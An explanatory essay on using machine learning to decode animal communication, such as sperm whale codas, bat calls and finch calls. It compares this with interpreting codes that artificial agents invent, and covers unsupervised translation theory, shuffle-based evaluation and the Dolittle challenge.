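# Decoding animal communication with machine learning, and what it teaches about interpreting codes invented by artificial agents

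## What decoding an unknown communication system involves

Many animals call, click or sing to others of their species, and biologists have recorded these sounds for decades. Machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following written rules, now lets researchers sort hundreds of thousands of these recordings. Some also hope to find out what the sounds mean. Project CETI (the Cetacean Translation Initiative) studies sperm whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica, while the Earth Species Project, a research organisation, looks for methods that work across many species.

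Researchers decoding unknown communication systems all start with a large body of recordings, no dictionary, and nobody who speaks both languages (if "language" is even the right word). A linguist who arrives in a village knowing none of the local speech is much better off, because she can point at a dog to ask for the word and can assume that the villagers talk about dogs, water and their relatives. She could do neither with whales. *Deep audio embeddings for vocalisation clustering* (Best, Paris and colleagues, 2023) compares the work to transcribing speech without understanding the sounds.

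A similar problem has come up in artificial intelligence. Programs that learn to solve a task together can invent a code for it that their developers often cannot read.

### Signals, units, repertoires and embeddings

A signal is a sound, movement or message that a sender produces because of its effect on a receiver. In animals, "because" usually refers to evolution. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) gives a standard definition, under which a behaviour is a signal if it evolved because it affects others and if those others evolved to respond to it. A predator's height fails the first condition because, although it may frighten prey, it did not evolve to do so. Biologists call it a cue. A push fails the second condition because the pushed animal has no evolved response to pushing. In artificial agents, "because" refers to training. An agent sends a message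 because similar messages earned it a reward before.

Recordings of animals include sounds that aren't communication. Sperm whales click to find prey as well as to exchange codas, the short patterned series of clicks they use when socialising. A recording of fruit bats contains sonar clicks and the rattle of the cage along with the calls they make when squabbling.

Once the analyst has the right sounds, she divides them into units, the smallest pieces she will work with, such as clicks, syllables or calls. She usually cuts at the silences. Salis, Martin and Girard-Buttoz (2025), in *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences*, review how this goes wrong in crows and their relatives, some of which vocalise at length with hardly a pause and slide from one type of call into another. Even a unit that is easy to separate may have no meaning by itself.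 They cite the pied babbler, a bird that combines two calls, A and B, into the sequences AB and BAB, which differ in meaning even though B alone has none.

The repertoire is the set of distinct signal types that an animal or a group uses. Its size depends on how the analyst separates one type from another, which is a judgement. One count of northern raven calls listed 79 kinds of "caw". Best and colleagues note that human experts disagree about how finely to divide signals, and that sorting a large repertoire by hand is slow.

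An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a sound, so that similar sounds get similar lists. Best and colleagues make theirs with an auto-encoder, a pair of neural networks. They first turn each call into a picture of pitch against time, 128 points by 128. One network compresses the picture into a much shorter list of numbers, the other rebuilds the picture from that list, and training adjusts both until the copy resembles the original. The training doesn't require calls to be labelled by type. A second program then groups calls with similar lists, and a biologist examines the groups and decides whether they deserve names. The groups depend on which sounds the model represents as similar, and the animals may sort the same sounds differently.

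### Structure, information and use

Even a perfect catalogue of calls would be far from a translation. Accounts of animal communication often conflate three findings. Signals have structure if they are patterned. They carry information if they correlate with the caller, the addressee or the context, so a listener can guess one of those better than chance. They are used if receivers act on that information.

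In an invented example, a researcher records a colony of burrowing squirrels for a summer and finds that their alarm barks come in bursts of two or three, hardly ever one or four. This structure could exist even if the number of barks has no meaning. For example, a squirrel might bark until it runs out of breath, and some breaths are longer than others.

Suppose she goes back and records which predator is present each time, and finds that three barks go mostly with hawks and two with foxes. The number of barks then carries information, since anyone who knows the pattern can guess the predator from the sound. But the squirrels may not use that information. Hawks might frighten the caller more, so that it breathes harder and barks longer, while every squirrel in earshot runs at the first bark without waiting to hear how many follow. In that case, the number of barks would be a by-product of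 the caller's fear, and only the bark itself would be a signal.

To show that the animals use the difference between the two bursts, she has to observe listeners responding differently to each when no predator is present to prompt the response. She hides a loudspeaker in the grass and runs a playback experiment, which means playing the sounds to the animals and measuring what they do. They crouch and look up when they hear three barks, and stand tall and scan the ground when they hear two.

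That is good evidence of how the barks are used, but it does not give us an English translation. Three barks might mean "hawk", "something overhead" or "get down". Salis and colleagues raise this doubt about real calls. Ravens that find food give a call that brings other ravens, and it could equally mean "there is food" or "come here".

Vervet monkeys are the textbook case in which the levels seem to match. Smit describes different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and listeners that hide in a way that suits the predator. Much of the machine-learning work stops at an earlier level. The title of *Everyday bat vocalizations contain information about emitter, addressee, context, and behavior* states a finding about information, which leaves open how much of that information the bats use.

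### How researchers gather recordings, and why labels are scarce

The basic instrument at sea is the hydrophone, an underwater microphone. *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* uses recordings from a field team that followed groups of female and young sperm whales over some 2,000 square kilometres along the coast of Dominica between 2005 and 2018. Other teams leave the hydrophones in one place. For *OpenWhistle*, Mustun, Semenzin and colleagues (2026) did this at a reef in the Gulf of Aqaba, where five known bottlenose dolphins live in a large marine enclosure with access to the open sea. Over five years, they recorded about 180,000 whistles, or 114 hours of sound.

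A tag attached to the animal also records what the animal was doing. *An open-source bio-logger for studying cetacean behavior and communication* (Vogt, DelPreto and colleagues, 2025) describes the tag that Project CETI uses, which attaches to a whale's back with suction cups and logs depth, motion, temperature and light. A click reaches the tag's three hydrophones at slightly different times, which gives the direction it came from and helps to separate one whale's clicks from another's.

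Attaching a tag to a sperm whale is hard because the whale dives for about 45 minutes and then spends only eight to ten at the surface. In *Drone-based application of whale tags*, Vogt, Pagani and colleagues (2025) describe flying the tag out on a small racing drone and pressing it onto the whale's back. This took 75 seconds on average and worked in 55% of twenty attempts. Pilcher (2026) reports in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* that biologists in Sarasota Bay, Florida, use drones to film dolphins from above and see how they respond to a whistle. The same team briefly catches wild dolphins for health checks and fixes a hydrophone to each one's forehead, so it knows which animal whistled.

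Researchers can observe animals most closely in captive colonies. For *An annotated dataset of Egyptian fruit bat vocalizations across varying contexts* (2017), Prat, Taub and colleagues kept bats in soundproofed chambers under infrared cameras and recorded them around the clock for more than a year.

All this produces far more sound than information about its context. Decoding requires labels for who called, to whom and in what circumstances, and mostly a trained person has to add them piece by piece. Experts have labelled 8,354 of the 180,000 dolphin whistles, under 5%, and each label gives the type of whistle but not the circumstances. The bat team spent hundreds of hours annotating roughly 90,000 interactions from nearly 300,000 sound files. In about 44,000 recordings, they could tell which two bats were quarrelling but not which of them had called. The context labels were also coarse,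 with about 70% of the annotations falling under two headings: "sleeping", which covers anything that happened in the sleeping cluster, and "general", which means that no particular context applied.

Even in an aviary, it is hard to tell which bird called. For *Who Called?*, Basha, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded ten zebra finches, three or four at a time, with five microphones and three cameras. A typical call lasts about an eighth of a second, and birds call over one another, so each finch also wore a small backpack with a sensor that picks up the vibration of its own body when it calls. People then checked 39,329 candidate calls by hand and kept 33,625. Most of the calls they discarded overlapped with another bird's call.

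Researchers also have to decide which circumstances of a call to record. Salis and colleagues compare a chimpanzee study that tracked 24 kinds of event with a bonobo study that tracked 336 features of the situation. A short list may miss what matters to the animal, while a long one may leave too few calls for each feature and produce more matches by chance.

Data are especially scarce for whales. Field trials of the CETI tag produced 44 hours of recordings from ten deployments, and Vogt, DelPreto and colleagues write that large language models and similar methods need orders of magnitude more data than anyone has gathered from marine animals. Methods that learn from unlabelled sound are therefore appealing.

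### How artificial agents come to have a code

Researchers can watch artificial agents develop a code from nothing. The usual set-up is the sender-receiver game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. The sender sees something the receiver cannot and sends a symbol. The receiver acts on the symbol alone, and both get the same reward if the act fits what the sender saw. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, stresses that the symbols have no meaning at the start and that the players need no prior language in which to think about them.

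*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) surveys sender-receiver games played by neural networks. In a typical game, the sender gets two photographs, say of a dog and a car, with the car marked as the target, and emits one symbol from a fixed alphabet. The receiver gets the symbol and the same photographs in random order, and must pick the target. Nobody tells the networks how to use the symbols. Over many rounds, training strengthens whatever led to reward, which produces an emergent code.

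The smallest interesting case has two objects, a cup and a shoe, and two symbols, X and Y. A fair coin toss determines which object the sender sees. If the sender uses a different symbol for each object and the receiver picks a different object for each symbol, there are four possible combinations of their strategies.

| | Receiver picks cup for X, shoe for Y | Receiver picks shoe for X, cup for Y |
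|---|---|---|
| **Sender uses X for cup, Y for shoe** | always right | always wrong |
| **Sender uses Y for cup, X for shoe** | always wrong | always right |

Two of the four are perfect codes, and they are mirror images. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, uses urns to describe a simple way players could arrive at one of them. The sender has an urn for each object, and each urn starts with one X ball and one Y ball. The receiver has an urn for each symbol, and each starts with one cup ball and one shoe ball. Suppose the cup comes up, the sender draws X from the cup urn, and the receiver draws "cup" from the X urn. They have succeeded, so each puts the ball back along with another of the same kind. The next time the cup comes up, the sender's chance of drawing X is two in three instead of one in two. After a failure, they add no balls. Early successes make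 the same choices more likely later, so which perfect code the players reach depends on luck. Skyrms reports a proof that in this simplest game they reach one of the two with probability one.

An outsider who sees only the complete log of symbols, XYYXYXX and so on for a million rounds, cannot tell what X means, because under either code the log looks like a string of fair coin tosses. Measuring the information each symbol carries does not help. Freeborn, following Skyrms, defines the information a symbol carries about an object as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the object's probability given the symbol and its probability beforehand. X therefore carries log₂(1 ÷ ½), or one bit, about the cup if it always goes with the cup, and the same amount about the shoe if it always goes with the shoe. The outsider can learn which object X means only by seeing some of the objects or what the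 receiver picked.

However, if the outsider knew that the cup came up nine times in ten, the more common symbol would almost certainly mean "cup". Real communication has many such uneven frequencies, and the hope of translating it from recordings alone depends on them.

In the two "always wrong" boxes, the symbol reveals the object completely and the receiver's choice depends entirely on the symbol, but every round fails. Skyrms concludes that a code can carry information, and a receiver can respond to it every time, with neither player benefiting. Lazaridou and Baroni use the term positive signalling when messages reflect what the sender sees or does, and positive listening when messages change what the receiver does. These correspond to information and use in the squirrels' case. Positive signalling can occur without positive listening, because a receiver may ignore a perfectly informative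 message.

### Why researchers compare the two problems

Lazaridou and Baroni describe decoding agents' messages as linguistic fieldwork with "an alien race". The analyst does not know where one "word" stops and the next begins, or whether a symbol keeps its meaning from one situation to another. Students of animal calls have long struggled with both questions, and have had to develop methods that work without interviewing the receivers. With artificial agents, unlike animals, researchers have ground truth, or independent knowledge of the right answer. The experimenter chose the objects, can keep every message, and can rerun the game with one symbol changed. Researchers could therefore test a method for decoding whale calls on a code whose meaning they can check, and might bring the caution learned in animal fieldwork to the study of agents. Whether animals and agents are alike enough for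 this to work is in dispute.

Researchers disagree about how much of an animal communication system they can decode from recordings alone. *Can AI Talk to the Animals?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Project CETI founder David Gruber and computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser have hopes for unsupervised translation, which learns from separate bodies of text in two languages without translated examples. *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (2023) represents the opposing view that a decoding must be confirmed by the animals' own responses. The Earth Species Project wants to use models to find candidate units and patterns in large collections of recordings, and playback experiments to tie those candidates to behaviour.

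## The view that recordings alone could be enough to translate

Project CETI planned from early on to test its translations on whales. Its roadmap, *Toward understanding the communication in sperm whales* (Andreas, Beguš and colleagues, 2022), proposed collecting recordings on a massive scale, finding their basic units, looking for larger language-like structures, and then checking the resulting models with playback experiments. It also raised the possibility of unsupervised translation.

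In the same year, four researchers from the project asked how far unsupervised translation could get without the last step. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that such translation already works between some human languages, such as English and French. The usual explanation is that people write about much the same things in both languages. If a program turns each body of text into a cloud of embeddings, the two clouds have similar shapes, and a simple transformation such as a rotation aligns them.

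This explanation offers little hope for translating whale communication. Most English text has no counterpart in anything a whale might communicate, so the two clouds should not match. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that translation may not require a match. It may be enough that correct translations from whale are a small part of all plausible English, provided that almost every incorrect way of translating would produce some implausible English.

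### Choosing the most plausible translator

Nobody can check a translation from sperm whale, so "A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication" defines accuracy using a hypothetical ground-truth translator, a mermaid fluent in both English and sperm whale. A translator's error is the share of whale utterances that it translates differently from her, with common utterances counting for more. Where English has no words for something, as might happen when whales discuss their sonar, she gives an approximation such as "(something about echolocation)". The mermaid can't help anyone translate, but defining error this way makes it possible to prove a claim such as "this method is wrong at most a tenth of the time".

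They also need a prior, a function that scores how plausible each English text is as a translation. A language model provides a rough one. GPT-3, the model they used, rated a sentence about a calf nursing from its mother over 1,000 times as probable as one about a calf nursing from its father, although both are grammatical. It also rated "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times as probable as the same sentence about a giant squid, which is the wrong ranking for a whale. But when they put "A sperm whale said:" in front, the squid sentence became more than 5,000 times as probable as the cheeseburger one.

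The method runs every candidate translator over all the recordings and keeps the one whose English is most plausible overall. If the recorded utterances are x₁ to xₘ, the candidates are f_θ and the prior plausibility of English text is given by ρ, the method picks the θ that minimizes the sum of log(1/ρ(f_θ(xᵢ))). This is the same as maximizing the product of the plausibilities, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Each candidate must give different utterances different translations. Otherwise, the winner could be a translator that turns everything into a very common phrase, such as "Hello".

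Proponents hope that a bad translator will eventually contradict itself. In one example, a whale says it has just come back from the reef, then mentions the many sea turtles there. A bad translator changes the first part to a return from the ocean basin. GPT-3 gave the two openings about the same probability, roughly 10⁻¹⁸. With the sentence about turtles at the reef added, the probability fell to about 10⁻²² for the correct version and about 10⁻²⁶ for the bad one, because the bad version hadn't mentioned a reef before. Replacing "reef" with "basin" throughout raises the bad version's probability only to about 10⁻²⁵, presumably because GPT-3's training text places few turtles in the deep ocean. The translator could change the turtles too, but it would then have to keep changing other details, and over enough conversations something should sound wrong.

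### Welsh sharks

Goldwasser and colleagues give a small example of how this could work. An English speaker who knows no Welsh has four English sentences: "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small shrimp-like animals). She also has three Welsh ones: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*.

*Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence and "eat" is in every English one, so they probably match. Only one sentence in each language names the same animal twice, so *siarc* is "shark". The only other animal named in a sentence with *siarc* is *eog*, and the only other one named with "shark" is "salmon", so those match too. That leaves *bennog* for "herring". She can also see that Welsh puts the verb first. These conclusions are roughly right (*bwytaodd* is really "ate"), and none of them relies on *siarc* looking like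 "shark".

It does rely on the sentence about the shark that eats sharks. If we delete that sentence from both languages, the Welsh sentences describe a food chain of three animals, *siarc*, *eog* and *bennog*, and the English sentences describe a chain of four. The short chain fits into the long one in two places. *Siarc*, *eog* and *bennog* could be shark, salmon and herring, or they could be salmon, herring and mysidacea. An English speaker already believes every sentence that either translation produces, so she could not choose between them however many times she heard the two remaining Welsh sentences.

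### How error depends on common ground

Goldwasser and colleagues generalize the shark example with what they call a knowledge graph. Each word is a dot, and an arrow from one dot to another stands for a sentence that speakers hold true, such as one about who eats whom. The English graph has n dots, with arrows placed at random. The animals' graph covers r of the same n things, but the analyst doesn't know which r. Each possible arrow in the animals' graph is copied from the English one with probability α, and otherwise whether it exists is decided by a new random draw. On the things both graphs cover, they agree completely when α is 1 and only by chance when α is 0. A translator in this model is a dictionary that pairs each animal word with an English word.

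They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error of the most plausible translator is at most

O( log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m) )

Here m is the number of animal sentences the analyst has recorded, and d is the average number of arrows per dot, a rough measure of how much there is to say about each thing. The O stands for a multiplier that doesn't depend on the other quantities.

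The number of recordings, m, appears only in the second term. Four times as many recordings halve that term, and with unlimited recordings it vanishes. More recordings don't change the first term, because it covers ambiguities like the one in the food chain, where two dictionaries fit everything the animals ever say. It shrinks only with more common ground or if the words have more connections.

For an English vocabulary of 10,000 words with 100 arrows per word, if we leave out the constant, α = 0.5 makes the first term ln(10,000) ÷ (0.5² × 100), or about 0.37. Up to 37% of translations might therefore be wrong, however long the recording goes on. With α = 0.1 the term is about 9.2, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The formula squares α, so a fivefold drop in common ground makes the term 25 times larger.

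Making the second term small also takes a lot of data. Suppose the animals have 1,000 words, α is 0.5 and the analyst has 180,000 sentences, the same as the number of whistles in the dolphin collection from the Gulf of Aqaba. The term is then about 0.45. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 3.7 million sentences.

The limit is even weaker in the full statement of the theorem, where the first term has a factor of 64 and d counts the arrows per word in the animals' graph. The factor raises the 0.37 to about 24. With 10,000 English words and α = 0.5, the proven limit on the error is above 1 for any animal vocabulary, however dense its connections. Translation could still work, since the true error may be far below this limit, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their work a first step whose bounds may not be tight. But the theorem can't support a forecast for whales. It does support the more surprising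 claim that, in this model, a richer language is easier to decode, because each word has more connections that can expose a wrong dictionary.

### Ruling out nonsense

The knowledge graph model assumes that the animals build sentences out of words. The second model, called "common nonsense", treats each utterance as a whole and requires only that some statements, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", make no sense to either the animals or English speakers. In this model, a random fraction α of all texts is nonsense. The mermaid never produces these texts and the prior gives them a plausibility of zero, so a translator that produces even one of them is ruled out.

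We can get the main result in a few steps. Consider a translator that is wrong on a share ε of utterances. Each wrong translation has a chance α of being nonsense, so a single recording exposes the translator with a probability of about αε. The chance that it survives m recordings is then about e^(−αεm). If there are |Θ| candidates, the expected number of survivors this bad is at most |Θ| times that, which is tiny once ε is well above ln|Θ|/(αm). The full theorem puts the error of the chosen translator at

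O( ln|Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|)) )

where |T| is the number of different things the animals say. It replaces m when it is the smaller of the two, because an analyst who has already heard everything learns nothing from hearing it again.

ln|Θ| reflects how many bits it takes to specify one translator out of the family. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits, which makes ln|Θ| about 6,930, and a tenth of all texts are nonsense. A million recordings of a language with at least a million different utterances give a bound of about 0.07, again without the constant. If the animals have only 50,000 different utterances, the bound is about 1.4, and more recordings can't improve it. A translator therefore has to be much simpler than the language it translates. Goldwasser and colleagues think this is realistic, because facts such as that calves nurse from their mothers have to be captured only in the prior, not in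 the translator. They also prove that the bound is close to the best possible in general, since for some families of translators no method could do much better.

They tested both models on artificial data. For the knowledge graph model, they generated English graphs of ten words, hid a dictionary, and searched exhaustively for the dictionary that best fitted the sampled sentences. Error fell as α rose and as the animals' vocabulary grew. For the common nonsense model, they used 100,000 source sentences and 100,000 random candidate translators, only one of them correct. More nonsense ruled out the wrong candidates faster.

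These experiments confirm the mathematics in worlds the researchers built to satisfy its assumptions. They also show how much computation the method requires. Pairing nine words with ten allows 3.6 million dictionaries, which a computer can check one by one. Pairing 1,000 words with 10,000 allows a number of dictionaries nearly 4,000 digits long. The theorems establish that the recordings contain enough information to pick out a good translator, but they don't give a practical way to find it.

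### Whether whales meet the assumptions

The theory starts from text, so someone must first transcribe the whale recordings into symbols. If the transcription merges two codas that whales treat as different, no translator can separate them again. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding notes on the caller's identity and the speed and loudness of the clicks, or even using the raw audio. But the theory requires translation to be reversible, with different utterances getting different translations, and nobody can rebuild a recording from its English translation. They sketch an extension for this case but prove no bound for it.

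The mermaid has the same difficulty. If she writes "(something about echolocation)" for two different remarks about sonar, her translation isn't reversible, so the theorems don't apply to it. The theorems require that English can express everything the animals can. Goldwasser and colleagues list the case where English can express only part of it as an open problem.

Her translation must also be among the candidates. In the knowledge graph model, every candidate is a word-for-word dictionary. None of these could correctly translate the babbler sequences AB and BAB, because B has no meaning by itself and so has no correct entry. The common nonsense model allows more complicated translators, but this makes |Θ| larger and the guarantee weaker. If the candidates include every possible way of pairing utterances with English texts, there is no guarantee.

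The prior seems to me the weakest point, because nobody can measure α without already knowing what the animals communicate. Everything written about whales in English comes from people watching them. A prompt like "A sperm whale said:" therefore brings out what English writers would expect a whale to talk about, and the selection rule favours translators that meet those expectations. If whales mostly communicate things that would strike us as odd, the correct translator could lose to a wrong one whose translations sound more familiar. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to have the system write background notes along with its translations. If it concluded that whales measure time in naps, it could say so once, and "I just dove for 6 naps" would no longer count as implausible. But such a note also makes it easier to excuse a translation that is odd because it is wrong.

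The two models also make translation easier by placing arrows or nonsense at random, so two words are unlikely to have almost the same connections. Real vocabularies have many such pairs. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of "left" and "right", and swapping them would probably make few sentences about whales absurd. On the other hand, the models make every sentence equally common, so a translator can't use the uneven frequencies that would help in real life.

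Experience with human languages also gives reason for caution. According to the theory, translation without examples should need roughly as much data as translation with them. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that in practice unsupervised systems do worse than supervised ones, even with several orders of magnitude more text, and that a mismatch in subject matter is among the main reasons. The mismatch between whales and people is surely greater than any between two human languages. Artificial agents would make a fairer test, and *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) applies the approach to emergent codes. For whales, the approach also depends on whether their communication is complex enough, which is in dispute.

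### Judging a translator by shuffling its output

Even if the method worked, its users would need a way to know that it had. Goldwasser and colleagues say that millions of fluent and mutually consistent translations would be a good sign, but they also note that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

Language models can produce fluent translations of texts they don't understand. In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) asked several models to translate a Wikipedia article in Santali, a language of eastern India with little text online. GPT-3.5 produced an essay on the wild animals of the forest and the people who live among them. GPT-4 produced an account of the Sarna religion, with census figures. GPT-5 produced a history of a disused railway line in the city of Patna,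 which is the article's actual subject. A reader who knew no Santali and had no other source could not tell which translation was right.

Asking a language model to grade the English doesn't solve this. When Paradise and colleagues did so for translations of whole articles, GPT-4o-mini was rated above GPT-5, although many of its highly rated translations scored close to zero when compared with the English version of the article. More recently, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) found in *In the Blind* that automatic metrics that work without a reference translation still ranked fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations.

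Paradise and colleagues therefore propose to judge a translation by whether its order makes sense. They cut a conversation into turns and have the translator work on each turn without seeing the others. Then they show a language model the translated turns in their original order and in a shuffled order, and ask which version reads more naturally. They repeat this with ten random shuffles and show each pair twice, swapping which version comes first, because some models tend to pick whichever version comes first. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the original order, so guessing gives 0.5.

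A translator that makes things up one turn at a time cannot make its inventions fit together. When GPT-3.5 translated the Santali article paragraph by paragraph, its six paragraphs covered forest fires, a rebellion against the British, injustice in the world, councils of elders, a thirsty crow that drops stones into a water pot, and a man who outwits a tiger. These paragraphs make little sense together in any order, whereas all of GPT-5's were about the railway.

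The test needs a judge that can recognise the right order, and none existed until recently. On untranslated English articles, GPT-3.5 picked the original paragraph order 61% of the time, and GPT-5 picked it 96% of the time.

For the main experiment, Paradise and colleagues took ten articles in each of ten languages with small Wikipedias: Abkhazian, Dhivehi, Khmer, Lao, Moroccan Tamazight, Sanskrit, Santali, Tulu, Uighur and Yakut. Fifteen OpenAI models translated the first six paragraphs of each article. The researchers compared the shuffle scores with conventional scores, in which a language model rates each translation against the English article. Over all 1,500 combinations of article and translator, the correlation was 0.54. It was 0.96 across translators when they averaged each translator's scores over all the articles, and 0.86 when they averaged by language.

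Whale communication is much further from English than Khmer is, so they also had GPT-5 invent ten languages for imaginary aliens. Each speaker of one, Sidiku, is a single mind that can split into up to 64 pieces of stone and talks by shaking the ground. For these languages, each turn was a single sentence, and the correlations were 0.78 across translators and 0.94 across languages.

The high figures are averages, and averaging hides a lot of error. A correlation of 0.54 means the shuffle score accounts for less than a third of the variation in quality between individual translations. The 0.96 comes from ranking models as far apart as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, whereas researchers working on whales would have one language and perhaps a few translators, all of which might be bad. The invented languages also don't test translation without a dictionary, because each translator received a long description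 of the language and its speakers, including grammar and vocabulary. They show that the shuffle test can rank translations of strange material when the translators have had a lot of help.

### Coherent and wrong

A good translator can get a low score. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that call "I'm here. Where are you?" over and over. A perfect translation of these calls would make as much sense shuffled as in order, so it would score about 0.5. The test works only for animals whose turns depend on one another, as in their invented exchange where a young whale wants to dive and its mother answers that they surfaced only ten breaths ago.

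A high score is harder to interpret. Paradise and colleagues point out that if each segment began with its number in the sequence, a translator that understood only the numbers could get a perfect score. They expect anyone reading the output to notice. Other shortcuts would be harder to spot. If whales begin their exchanges with one kind of coda and end them with another, a translator could score well by rendering the first as a greeting, the second as a farewell, and everything in between as small talk. It would have found real structure in the recordings but made up the small talk.

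Consistent mistakes are a more serious problem, because they leave the order intact. *Alligators All Around* (Nielsen, Caswell and colleagues, 2025) describes how translation systems for languages with little data confuse words from the same domain, so that "lion" may come out as "alligator". If every lion in a story became an alligator, the events would still follow in order. In the invented squirrel colony, a translator could swap "hawk" and "fox" throughout and score just as well on the shuffle test.

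GPT-5's railway history may contain a mistake of this kind. In its version, passenger trains began to run on the line in 1974, but according to the English article, they ran until 1974. GPT-5 may have reversed the meaning, or the Santali article may differ from the English one, since Wikipedia articles in two languages are rarely direct translations. Either sentence fits between the events of 1962 and 2004, so shuffling can't show whether GPT-5 made a mistake.

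Paradise and colleagues also argue for relying on recordings because playing sounds to wild animals takes time and money and can harm them. They cite sperm whales that broke off their dives after hearing recorded killer whales, and song sparrows that produced 40% fewer young under constant playback of predator sounds. They then compare the two approaches mathematically, favouring experiments by assuming that each one yields up to one full bit of information about the best translator, as in a perfect game of twenty questions. If an experiment costs 2,400 times as much as a recording, a researcher with a quarter of the budget can afford 600 recordings for each experiment she gives up. With many experiments to replace, her translator will, with 99% probability, score at most about 0.05 worse on a scale from 0 to 1.

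The score in this theorem is not the mermaid's but one the researcher can compute from the translation and any observations she has, such as the shuffle score or the fit with where the whales were at the time. Paradise and colleagues accept that experiments may be especially useful for fine distinctions, unfamiliar content and questions about what would have happened otherwise. The squirrel translator that swaps "hawk" and "fox" gets the same shuffle score as the one that gets them right, and recording more barks would not change that. Playing the barks through a loudspeaker in the grass could separate the two translators in an afternoon, provided that squirrels look up when they hear the bark for "hawk".

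## The views that meaning must be tested on the animals

Many ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour, would still want to play calls to the animals through a loudspeaker and watch how they respond, however good the translator seemed. They hold that a signal's meaning lies in its effect on the animals that receive it. Analysing recordings can suggest what that effect is, but can't confirm it.

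A group of experts led by the biologist Christian Rutz made a similar argument in the journal *Science* in 2023. According to the University of St Andrews' *The code breakers*, they reasoned that animal signals have no Rosetta Stone, so researchers must work out meanings by careful observation and experiment. The group included Project CETI's head of AI and two founders of the Earth Species Project, so the positions overlap more than the arguments between them suggest.

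### The Doctor Dolittle challenge

Also in 2023, Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi of Tel Aviv University turned the ethologists' demand into a test. They named it after Doctor Dolittle, the children's-book character who learns animal languages from a parrot. ScienceAlert describes it as a homage to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. To pass Yovel and Rechavi's test, a machine must communicate with an animal in the animal's own signals, in several contexts, and get a measurable response.

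The demand for the animal's own signals excludes the talking buttons that some dog owners use, because the dogs have learned human signals. Pilcher describes a study in which many dogs responded suitably to buttons for words such as "outside" and "play", whoever pressed them. Critics say the study doesn't show what the words mean to the dogs. A dog that looks at the door on hearing "outside" might understand a place, an invitation, or just that the door tends to open next. *Hacking animal communication with AI* (2023) explains that Yovel and Rechavi also exclude trained responses, because an experimenter who trains an animal to respond learns about the training rather than about natural communication.

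The demand for several contexts exists because machines can already communicate with animals in one. A robotic bee has performed the waggle dance, which honeybees use to indicate where food is, and real bees flew to the place it indicated. The robot used the bees' own signal and got a measurable response years before anyone proposed using large language models to communicate with animals, but it could do nothing else. Yovel and Rechavi suspect that many animals communicate about only a few matters, such as alarm and courtship, which would limit any conversation no matter how good the machine became.

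Naming the contexts is a problem because bats may have some that no human observer would think to list. Yovel's group sorted fruit bat calls by context, and a program then learned to recognise the context from the sound. Nautilus' *AI Could Help Humans Understand Animals* (2025) quotes Yovel's caution that the categories, such as feeding and mating, were "based on our human-biased perception". Bats may also convey part of the message by smell or posture, which a microphone cannot record.

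An animal's response can be hard to measure. A well-fed bird may understand a food call and still stay where it is. Other responses may be too slight for people to notice, and Yovel and Rechavi warn that a program trained to look for them may find ones that aren't there.

The challenge is now an annual competition with prize money, chaired by Yovel. Jeremy Coller Foundation's *Scientists win US$100,000 in 2026 Coller Dolittle prize* (2026) sets out the rules. Entrants must use non-invasive methods and the animal's own signals, in more than one context, and show a measurable response. A grand prize of $500,000 in cash or a $10 million investment will go to the first team whose animal communicates with them without recognising that they are human. The annual prize has been easier to win than the rules suggest. The Brussels Times' *Animals-humans* reports Yovel's admission that the first year's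 projects did not really meet all the criteria.

The 2026 winner, Julie Elie, had trained zebra finches to press buttons that played finch calls, with seeds as the reward for one type of call. Under a strict reading of the 2023 essay, a trained response like this wouldn't count. The training did let the birds show which of their own calls they group together, which recordings don't settle. But learning which call earns seeds doesn't show how a finch responds when another finch makes that call.

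### Information or influence

Ethologists who agree that tests are needed disagree about what the tests show. Some say a signal gives the receiver information, while others say it influences the receiver and that describing it in terms of information is unnecessary or misleading.

Drew Rendall, Michael Owren and Michael Ryan made the case for influence in *What do animal signals mean?* (2009). *Animal communication between information and influence* (Scarantino, 2010) quotes them as calling it "ill-posed" to ask what information animal signals convey. They thought the question treated calls as if they were sentences. The sound of the word "eagle" has no particular connection with eagles, whereas an alarm call startles listeners because it is abrupt and noisy. Human speakers also take account of what their listeners know and believe, but monkeys show little sign of doing so.

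Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010) take the argument further in *Redefining animal signaling*. They accept information in the statistical sense, in which the symbol X carried one bit about the cup. They object to the idea, which often accompanies it, that the caller packs content into the call and the listener unpacks it. Nobody has explained how to test whether a call contains such content. They therefore define signalling as the use of specialised behaviour or anatomy to influence what another individual does, now or later. Unlike the definition Smit gives, this doesn't require receivers to have evolved a response, so even a push could be a signal if pushing had evolved to influence others.

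Their best case is the túngara frog. A male calls with a "whine" and sometimes adds a "chuck", which makes the call much more attractive to females. The chuck is strongest at the pitches that one organ in the female's inner ear detects best. Females of related species also prefer calls with chucks, even though their own males never make them, so the preference probably came first and males evolved a sound that exploits it. The chuck may therefore carry no information about the male, and a researcher who assumed it did could spend years looking for it.

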